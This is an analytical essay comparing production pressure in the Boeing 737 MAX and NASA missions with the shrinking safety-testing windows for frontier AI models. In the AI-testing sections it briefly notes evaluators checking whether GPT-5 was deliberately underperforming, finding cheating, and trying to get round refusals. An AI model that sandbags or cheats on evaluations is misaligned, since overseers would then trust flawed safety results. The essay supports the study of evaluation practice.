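Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

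The fullest account of the pressure on Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

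Competition clearly changed Boeing's plans. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that putting new engines on the 737 made little commercial sense and that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft instead. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

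This is unusually good evidence that a rival can change a company's product and timetable within months, which is close to link 1. But choosing to update an existing aircraft is not itself a safety shortcut, and an update might have needed less testing time than a new design.

The programme's managers also installed countdown clocks in a conference room, one for the aircraft's first power-up and another for its first flight. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee that the clocks were there to generate excitement, but also that there was a schedule to meet. The chief engineer, Michael Teal, said they were meant to keep everyone on schedule.

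### Avoiding simulator training

The most direct evidence is about pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and made the aircraft less attractive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found internal records showing that this aim affected design decisions.

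In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed. Most pilots later flew the MAX without knowing MCAS existed. The record of the 2013 discussion was made five years before the first crash, and it connects a commercial aim to the system that failed.

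The same aim was also a reason not to add synthetic airspeed, a backup method of calculating airspeed that Boeing already used on its 787. In February 2013, a Boeing pilot warned in an email that making it standard would probably jeopardise the training target. An internal document recommended it for the 737 a year later, but managers rejected it over cost and training. Synthetic airspeed might have helped the Indonesian crew realise that a sensor had failed, but it would probably have made less difference in Ethiopia, where the pilots had already diagnosed the problem correctly.

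Boeing also had warnings about how pilots would respond. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2016, Boeing engineers asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if its sensor failed. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately.

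Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, giving it more power to move the aircraft's tail. The company later acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests it ran before the redesign. This was a safety shortcut if repeat tests were needed, but the committee's account does not establish that Boeing skipped them to save time.

Most of these decisions are evidence of production pressure, but only some are evidence of schedule pressure, because giving the engineers another six months would not have made simulator training cheaper for airlines.

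### Pressure on inspectors and factory workers

The committee also obtained an internal survey from November 2016 of employees involved in certifying Boeing's aircraft. The FAA lets some of them check designs on its behalf, although Boeing pays their wages. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Of these, 80% had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the difficulty of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

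The 39% figure is worrying for people whose job is to check safety independently. The survey measured link 2 directly, before either crash. But not all respondents worked on the MAX, and the survey did not establish how many had approved something they would otherwise have rejected. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% knew how to report undue pressure, though that doesn't mean they felt safe doing so.

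Some of the committee's evidence comes from the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where output rose from 42 aircraft a month in 2014 to 52 at its peak. Late parts forced workers to do jobs out of sequence. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, warned that tired employees and schedule pressure were endangering quality, and he later recommended pausing production. Boeing did not reduce the production rate until after the second crash.

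Pierson's warning came before the crashes, so it does not depend on hindsight. However, the committee found no evidence that the factory problems he identified contributed to either accident. Those problems support the claim that Boeing put production ahead of safety concerns, but they don't help explain why MCAS relied on one sensor.

### What other investigators emphasised

Other investigations gave schedule pressure less attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concentrated on certification. It found that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It did report signs of undue pressure on some Boeing staff who did certification work.

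Indonesia's accident report, also from 2019, listed nine contributing factors, and schedule pressure was not among them. The nine included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, an incorrectly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, blamed MCAS, but American and French investigators objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance.

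These findings are compatible with the House committee's, because accident investigators mainly explain what happened to the aircraft and why its safeguards failed, whereas the committee also asked what had motivated Boeing. But the accident findings show how many other things had to go wrong. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the system MCAS was using. The crew landed safely but did not record what they had done, so the next crew did not know about it.

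In January 2024, a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at the factory had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production beyond 38 of the aircraft a month until it improved its quality control. Workers told the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, that they had been under pressure to work too fast. But in 2025 the board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts.

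### How the cases compare

The three cases differ in where the pressure came from and in how closely investigators could connect it to a decision.

| | *Challenger* | *Columbia* | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of pressure | A promised number of flights | A fixed date for the space station | Competition with Airbus |
| Safety decision it may have affected | Flying with a faulty joint, and launching in the cold | Flying on after an earlier foam strike, and not getting pictures of the wing | Playing down MCAS to avoid scrutiny and training |
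| Best evidence of that effect | Testimony after the accident | The board's inference | Company records from before the crashes |

Of the three cases, only the 737 MAX involved a commercial rival whose product changed Boeing's plans. The shuttle faced some competition because it carried satellites for paying customers. The House Committee on Science and Technology noted that Congress and the White House had wanted "internationally competitive flight costs", and that NASA was trying to become something like a competitive business. But no competitor's launch date forced NASA to launch Challenger on 28 January 1986, and the Node 2 date came from NASA's need to convince its own government.

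*Challenger* and *Columbia* suggest that an organisation without a rival can put itself under severe pressure by promising more than it can comfortably deliver. They are therefore poor evidence that competition leads companies to neglect safety. An AI company with no competitors could also overpromise to satisfy its investors or customers.

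## How far can accident investigations show that pressure causes accidents?

An investigation can show that pressure contributed to one accident if records from before the accident connect the pressure to a decision that helped cause it. It cannot show how often pressure leads to accidents, or even that organisations under pressure have more accidents, because investigators rarely study similar projects that went well.

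### What accident reports leave out

Suppose an industry runs 1,000 projects, 700 of them under heavy pressure, and the pressure has no effect. Every project has a 2% risk of failure, so 20 fail, 14 of them under pressure. Anyone who reads only the 20 accident reports learns that 70% of the failures involved heavy pressure, which looks like strong evidence that pressure causes failures.

Investigators who expect to find pressure can raise the figure. If they also report pressure in half of the other six failures, the share becomes 17 out of 20, or 85%.

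The accident reports do not reveal how common pressure was among the projects that succeeded. In this example it was also 70% (686 of 980). Comparing failure rates gives the same answer:

| What is really happening | Failure rate under pressure | Failure rate without pressure | Share of failures that reports link to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure has no effect | 2% (14 of 700) | 2% (6 of 300) | 70% |
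| Pressure has no effect, but investigators over-report it | 2% (14 of 700) | 2% (6 of 300) | 85% |
| Pressure doubles the risk | 4% (28 of 700) | 2% (6 of 300) | 82% |

Accident reports can provide only the last column, and the figure there is higher when investigators exaggerate the role of harmless pressure than when pressure doubles the risk.

Adding successful projects helps only if researchers measure pressure the same way in successes and failures. If they used the investigators' inflated count for the failures and an accurate count for the successes, projects under pressure would seem to fail 2.4 times as often as the others (17 of 703, compared with 3 of 297). A fair comparison needs ratings of pressure made before the outcome, or by people who don't know it. Testimony from people who have left AI companies is similarly incomplete unless somebody also asks those who stayed.

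Business books often have the opposite problem, because they mostly describe companies that survived. The management researcher Jerker Denrell argued in 2003 that leaving out failures makes risky practices look better than they are. Suppose 100 firms gamble on a new product and 100 play safe. Half of the gamblers go bankrupt and the rest double their profits, while the cautious firms' profits stay the same. The gamble gains nothing on average, but among the surviving firms, the gamblers earn twice as much. Denrell adds in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2004) that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

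### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Because investigators know how a case ended, hindsight bias can make the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Fischhoff tested this on students in Israel in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. The students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Others read the same text with an added sentence that gave one of the four as the true outcome. Each outcome went to a different group, so most of these students were given a false one.

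Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning. Those who believed that the British had won read the same text and put the chance at 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The outcome students believed had happened also changed which facts they considered important. They rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. An accident can likewise make a warning memo seem like the central fact of the case, even though it arrived alongside many warnings about faults that never hurt anyone.

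In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known. Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to eliminate this bias.

After an accident, it can be reasonable to raise an estimate of how dangerous a design was, because the accident is evidence about the design. The mistake is to assume that people had that evidence beforehand. Fischhoff's experiments also don't show how large hindsight bias is for rare disasters, because even the least likely outcome in them had an average estimated probability of 6% beforehand. This rose to 12% among students who believed the outcome had happened.

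Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 people, and two failures. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original experiment was hard to replicate. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect as 0.40 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome would rate it as more predictable than about 66% of people who don't. A bias of that size is a reason to give less weight to an investigator's view of how obvious a danger was, but not to ignore it.

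Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions or gambles and learned how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the same decision more favourably when it ended well.

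The first study had only 20 participants. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* reports that they found an effect in the same direction. Outcome bias could affect, for example, how people see Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers before *Challenger*, which would probably look more reasonable if the joints had held until NASA replaced them.

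### Do investigators find what they look for?

An investigator's training can also influence the result. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contains an accident model, which is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

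An investigation manual that lists deadlines as a cause could make schedule pressure look more important than it was, because investigators will ask about deadlines and nearly every project has some. If the manual covers only equipment and crew, investigators may never ask, and pressure could look less important than it was. This may help explain why the House committee emphasised the pressure on Boeing, while Indonesia's accident investigators did not.

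But a study of manuals cannot show how strongly they influence the people who use them. A better test would be to give several teams the same evidence but different manuals, and see whether they reach different conclusions.

The same habit can protect a theory from being proved wrong. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents have contradicted accepted ideas about safety only until somebody explained them in hindsight as fitting an existing theory. Rasmussen's model of drift is vulnerable to this problem.

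### What documents can prove about one accident

Besides noting that a project was under pressure, investigators can follow a decision through memos, test records and emails from before the accident to find out why people made it. This method is called process tracing.

How strongly a document suggests that pressure mattered depends on how often it would exist if pressure had made no difference. Countdown clocks probably hang in many offices where nobody skips a test. Suppose they hang in 60% of projects where the deadline changed a safety decision and 40% of projects where it didn't. After seeing a clock, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should be 60% sure that the deadline changed a decision. An email canceling a test to save the launch date is much stronger evidence. If such emails exist in 20% of projects where the deadline changed a decision and 1% of the others,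 someone who started with the same belief should be about 95% sure after seeing one.

To connect the email to the accident, an investigator must also show that the test would probably have gone ahead without the pressure, and that it would have exposed the fault. Boeing's 2013 record about how to describe MCAS nearly meets this standard on motive, but it is less conclusive about what would have happened if staff had described the software differently.

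Investigators also search failed projects much more thoroughly than anyone searches successful ones. Few people read as much about an aircraft that has not crashed as the House committee's staff read about the 737 MAX, so it is hard to know how many similar documents exist for those aircraft.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows what process tracing can and can't establish. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that the lander's legs probably sent a false signal as they unfolded, causing the software to register a touchdown and switch off the engines too early. A ground test had missed the problem because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated it with the correct wiring.

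The assessment team traced the poor testing to a project with no room for error. Mars launches are possible for about a month every 26 months, so the launch date was fixed. The budget was also fixed, and it was at least 30% too small.

Pressure could plausibly have led engineers to miss a fault that caused the loss of the spacecraft, but the evidence has two gaps. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody knows for certain that the engines stopped early. The team's summary also gives no reason why engineers didn't repeat the test, so the link to time or money is an inference.

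Even without these gaps, the case would not show how often such pressure leads to accidents. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many other projects under similar pressure skipped a test and succeeded anyway.

### Comparing missions that failed and succeeded

The board that investigated the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft blamed some NASA projects for overemphasizing cost and schedule cuts. Its report for NASA (2000) relied heavily on seven other investigations of failures, which could not show whether successful missions had made similar cuts.

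The assessment team that studied the Mars Polar Lander did better by comparing three failed missions with three successful ones. Two of the successes, Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder, also had inflexible launch dates, so a fixed date alone was not enough to make a mission fail. The team thought these missions succeeded because they had enough money, slack, and experienced managers. Pathfinder cost about $200 million, while the failed Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander together cost about $190 million and carried about three times as much science.

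The third success, Deep Space 1, started with too little slack, but NASA reduced its goals and delayed its launch by several months. The comparison is informative, but six missions are too few to separate the effects of money, time and management. The reviewers also knew which missions had failed.

In 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, compared over 40 American space missions launched between 1990 and 1999. He ranked each spacecraft on 21 features, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged the ranks into a complexity index from 0 to 1. He could then check whether a mission had less time than others of similar complexity.

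*Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008) presents results from this work by a colleague. NASA missions that failed or lost some of their abilities had an average complexity of 93%, compared with 58% for successful ones. Bitten describes a "no-fly zone", where missions had too little time or money for their complexity.

Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, tried to reproduce Bearden's results at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They used 14 features instead of the original 21, because several of those largely measured the same thing. They also lacked data on two missions. Complexity explained only 7% of the variation in development time in their analysis, compared with 46% in Bearden's, so it barely predicted how long a mission normally took.

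They also found that only half of the failed missions had less money or time than average for their complexity, which is roughly what one would expect if neither money nor time had any effect. Goddard had a reason to defend its small, quick missions, but a result that changes this much after modest changes to the data only weakly supports either side.

The problem is visible in individual missions. Bearden's formula for typical development time was:

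months = 20.4 × e^(1.24 × complexity)

The table applies it to four Mars missions, using figures from Smart and colleagues' data.

| Mission | Complexity | Months predicted | Months taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 62 | 30 | Failed |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 53 | 30 | Failed |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 51 | 36 | Succeeded |
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 71 | 18 | Succeeded |

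All nine missions classed as planetary in the data took less time than the formula predicts, and only two failed completely. Mars Global Surveyor had the least time relative to its complexity, but it reused instruments and several other systems from an earlier mission. The index does not capture how much such reuse shortens a project.

### Does a fixed launch date make failure more likely?

Planetary missions can launch only when the planets are in suitable positions. Bitten compares 10 of these missions with 56 that orbited the Earth, which could more often launch late. The planetary missions overran their schedules by 3.9% on average, compared with 38.3% for the Earth-orbiting missions.

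Only 30% of the planetary missions succeeded fully, compared with 84% of the Earth-orbiting ones. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand times. The difference in complete failures, 30% compared with 9%, is less certain, because chance alone would produce one that large about 9% of the time. The results also depend on which missions one includes, since another table in the same presentation lists a 50% success rate for NASA's planetary missions.

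*The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (Bitten, Bearden and colleagues, 2003) suggests that fixed launch dates are one reason planetary missions fail more often. But these missions are also harder, because they travel for months or years, have to navigate precisely, and sometimes land on ground nobody has seen up close. A fixed date probably adds to the risk, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

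The Mars Exploration Rovers were a rare test of a warning made before the outcome was known. In 2003, The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reported that they had a complexity of 0.81 and a development time of 34 months, which put them among the failures on Bearden's schedule chart. Their budget put them among mostly successful missions, and Bearden thought NASA had funded them adequately. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and worked for years, although NASA had designed them to last 90 days.

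NASA made up for the short schedule by bringing in staff early, running double and triple shifts and building extra test equipment. Bitten reports that the cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. One project cannot refute a statistical pattern, but this one shows that a team with a fixed date can sometimes avoid shortcuts by spending more. The European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter also succeeded, though it was built in four years instead of the usual six. Its project manager said that the team was under heavy pressure near the end but did not drop any planned tests.

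### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In 1992, NASA administrator Daniel Goldin introduced a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", which favoured many small missions with short schedules and tight budgets over a few large ones. Its record is useful because it includes both successes and failures.

Mosher, Bitten and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating Small Satellites*, compared 18 of these missions with 10 traditional ones, before the two Mars spacecraft failed later that year:

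| | "Faster, better, cheaper" | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average development time | 3.6 years | 7.1 years |
| Average cost (1998 dollars) | $96 million | $654 million |
| Complete failures | 5 of 18 (28%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Complete or partial failures | 8 of 18 (44%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The quicker missions failed more often, but there were so few missions that chance alone would produce a gap this large in complete failures more than a third of the time. One of the five was a spacecraft that NASA cancelled before launch. The policy changed budgets and spacecraft size as well as schedules, so even a larger comparison could not isolate the effect of time.

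The success rate of NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions depends heavily on what people count. Ward's *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) counts 16 missions, of which 10 succeeded (63%). Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports that Goldin told a Senate panel NASA had launched 146 payloads in eight years and all but 10 missions had succeeded (about 93%), but that figure covers NASA's launches in general. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Mosher and colleagues list Mars Global Surveyor as a partial failure, while NASA's assessment team called it an extraordinary success.

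Ward points out that nine of the first ten missions succeeded and four of the five in 1999 failed, and argues that a flawed policy would have spread the failures more evenly. But the pattern would also fit a policy that put staff under growing strain. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the Mars missions, went from 1–4 flight projects at a time to 10–15, while experienced managers retired. Goldin admitted that he had "pushed too hard".

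Ward thinks success per dollar is a better measure than success per attempt, because all 16 missions together cost less than the Cassini mission to Saturn. *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (Dillon and Madsen, 2015) supports this view. It found that, among NASA's unmanned missions from 1974 to 2007, those under the policy led to more scientific publications per dollar than other types.

This is a sensible way to judge space probes, since NASA can withstand some losses and they injure nobody. Ward accepts that people tolerate failure less when a spacecraft has a crew. If a failure can also hurt outsiders, the mission's price leaves out part of the loss, and a policy that looks efficient by this measure may do more harm than good.

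## Has the time for safety testing of frontier AI models shrunk?

Testing time has shrunk for some testers, but the public evidence does not show a steady decline. OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had only days with a new OpenAI model in early 2025. Later that year, one external evaluator had four weeks with GPT-5. Public sources also do not show whether developers now do less testing in total, because a company can shorten the testing period but add testers, computers or automated tests.

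### Four different measures

People who say testing time has shrunk may mean the interval between releases, the testing window, the total testing effort, or the time left to act on the results. Suppose a company releases a model on 2 February. On 2 March it gives ten testers a near-final version of its next model. They finish on 20 March, and the company releases the model on 30 March.

| Measure | In this example |
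|---|---|
| Interval between releases | 8 weeks |
| Testing window | 4 weeks |
| Total testing effort | 150 person-days, plus computing power |
| Time left to act on the results | 10 days |

One of these measures can rise while another falls. If the company instead gave 30 testers two weeks and they used all of it, the window would halve and the effort would double, but no time would be left to fix the problems they found.

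Outsiders can easily see only the interval between releases, which is also the measure that reveals least about testing.

### How often do developers release new models?

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pace from results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It uses an archive covering 2023 to 2026 to measure how long each company typically took to beat its own best score.

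| Company | Median months between improvements | Improvements counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 127 |
| Anthropic | 2.9 | 117 |
| xAI | 3.0 | 23 |
| Google | 3.6 | 74 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 47 |

These figures are only a rough guide to release dates. When a company beats its own best score, it has usually released a better model. But a cheaper model that doesn't beat that score isn't counted, so releases are probably more frequent than the figures indicate. The figures also combine more than three years of data, so they cannot show a trend.

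Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, does give a trend. It counts major text and reasoning models from seven companies, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023:

| Period | Releases | Average gap between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 days |

The eight-day gap is between consecutive releases by any companies in the group. On average, each company released a model about every 55 days in that half-year, and its testers only had to test that company's models.

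The average gap between releases across companies also shrinks when the count includes more companies. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Adding ten Chinese companies to the count cut the gap to about six days but didn't give any company's testers less time.

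Counts for single companies are more useful. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, an analysis of five companies from 2023 to mid-2026, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases. According to 新智元, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, up to late September. But its Opus models came out 57 and 60 days apart, on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, so the faster pace came from other models released in between.

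The pace can also slow. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a lull among the leading companies in August 2026, while the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their wide release.

A company can test several models at once, so its testing window can be longer than the interval between its releases. The average number of models in testing is the window divided by the interval. With a release every 26 days, a four-week window means about one model in testing at any time, while a six-month window means about seven. Releasing often therefore increases the resources needed to maintain a long window.

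### How long have testers had?

Testers, journalists and researchers have reported some testing windows. The figures below for GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Those for the two Claude Sonnet models come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

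METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed how long it had access to GPT-4.5, and did the same for GPT-5 in its report on that model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the dates of its later evaluations but not the length of access.

| Model | Release | Who had access | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Up to six months |
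| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | "Little time" |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | One week or less |
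| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Not stated in METR's list |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's list |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's list |

The table shows that some testers had a week or less with important models in 2025. It doesn't show a trend, because the rows describe different groups of testers. GPT-4's six months is the longest that any of OpenAI's testers had, while most of the later figures are for outsiders, who may get a model long after the company's own staff.

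METR's figures for OpenAI models, which are more directly comparable, show that the window grew from one week with GPT-4.5 to four weeks with GPT-5, about five months later. External evaluators had about a week with each of the two Claude Sonnet models. These comparisons don't support a continuing decline during 2025, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a general pattern.

The time an external evaluator gets can also be a poor measure of how long the developer tested the model itself. OpenAI (2025) wrote in GPT-4.5's system card that it had done "extensive safety evaluations" before release. This could be true even though METR had only a week, because OpenAI's staff could have started much earlier. Readers could judge this more easily if OpenAI published the start and end dates of its own testing.

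### What happened at OpenAI in April 2025?

The best-known evidence that testing time has shrunk is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. They said staff and outside groups had recently gotten just days for their evaluations, and that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless".

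The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. One was about fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised data. Testers do this to find out how much help a determined user could get from the model, for example in making a biological weapon. OpenAI had promised such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

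The other complaint was that OpenAI ran tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then kept changing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it faced no standard requirement for fine-tuning and documented its methods openly.

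Automation could explain why the tests took less time, but not why fine-tuning tests were missing. The claim about checkpoints may be true, and OpenAI could support it by repeating a sample of the tests on the final model and publishing both sets of results.

Eight sources are good evidence that some testers had very little time for safety testing. They don't show how typical this was, because unhappy testers have more reason to speak to a journalist than satisfied ones. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the change if it uses the longest testing period for one model and the shortest for the other.

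One report about GPT-4 suggests that long testing periods can matter. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the tests said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers with a week might have missed them. But testers may find the same abilities faster in later models, because they know what to look for and already have the tests.

### How much time is enough?

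The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, sets the clearest standard. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the code, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had about that long with GPT-5, while external evaluators had at most a quarter of that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU published the code in July 2025, after GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out.

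The formula from the first section gives a schedule pressure of 0.75 if evaluators need 20 days and get five. But the formula uses the evaluators' own estimate of the time they need, which could be far below 20 days for a small update and well above it for a model with new abilities.

With one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try simple prompts, use public benchmarks and attempt to get round the model's refusals. In three weeks or less, they usually lack the time to:

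- design new tests or adapt existing ones
- build scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks
- repeat tests that failed

These limits matter because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in a first run, and the evaluators notice that a faulty connection to one of its tools caused many of the failures. They need four days to repair it and three to rerun the tasks, after which the model solves 45%. Evaluators with only one week in total, including the first run, would have to report 20%, and the model would look safer than it is.

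Longer windows have drawbacks too. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model can change significantly during those 20 days, so evaluators who start early may test a version quite different from the one the company releases. Evaluators could start early and save a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

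How much evaluators can learn in a given time also depends on their access to the model. If they can see only its answers, they have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words can give them a more precise estimate. Without such access, extra testing time may help less than it seems to.

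### Can developers do as much testing in less time?

Testing can take less time without becoming less thorough if computers do enough of the work. Suppose a full set of tests takes 40 working days, with 30 for running the tests and ten for people to examine strange results and plan follow-up tests. If automation makes running the tests ten times as fast, the full set takes 13 days. But speeding up that part further can't bring the total below ten days. If the company allows only five, its testers have to drop something, divide the remaining work among more people, or automate that work too.

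Automation can also add tests that people could not do by hand. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. This helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on tests, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. With the review and the checklist, METR learned more in its four weeks than it could have from test scores alone.

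Another way to save time is to run fewer tests and predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 15.6% with one known score, 8.4% with five, and 5.0% with ten.

This could save a lot of work on ordinary benchmarks, but it's a risky replacement for safety tests. Most of the benchmarks in the study measured general ability, and any single estimate can be further off than the median error. The method also assumes that a new model resembles earlier ones, but safety testers particularly need to find abilities that earlier models lacked.

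Developers can also spread tests over the months of training. If they test a checkpoint every few weeks, they may finish most of the work before the final testing window opens, and the short window would then understate the total effort. Testing early works less well for abilities that appear late in training or depend on tools the company adds just before release.

System cards can't reliably be used to measure total testing effort, because a developer may run tests that it doesn't publish, and a long report may describe tests that took little work. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers published with their models. They found little reporting on matters such as bias and environmental impact, and reporting on those two was declining. In interviews, developers said they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped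 people adopt the product or the rules required it. A decline in published tests could therefore come from less testing, less disclosure or both.

### Is there time to act on the results?

Even a thorough test can't improve a release if the results arrive too late. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that includes a question about how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. They are concerned that in-house and external evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which increases the risk of errors and misjudgments.

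The standard would also have developers name the exact version they tested and say what results would have changed their conclusions, which would make the answer more useful. A company that decides before testing which score would delay a release needs less time to argue about the result, but it still needs time to fix any problem and repeat the test.

OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before the safety team had run its tests, according to Windows Central. A source said, "We basically failed at the process." Like the countdown clocks at Boeing, the invitations made a delay more awkward, but they don't prove that anyone would have ignored a bad result.

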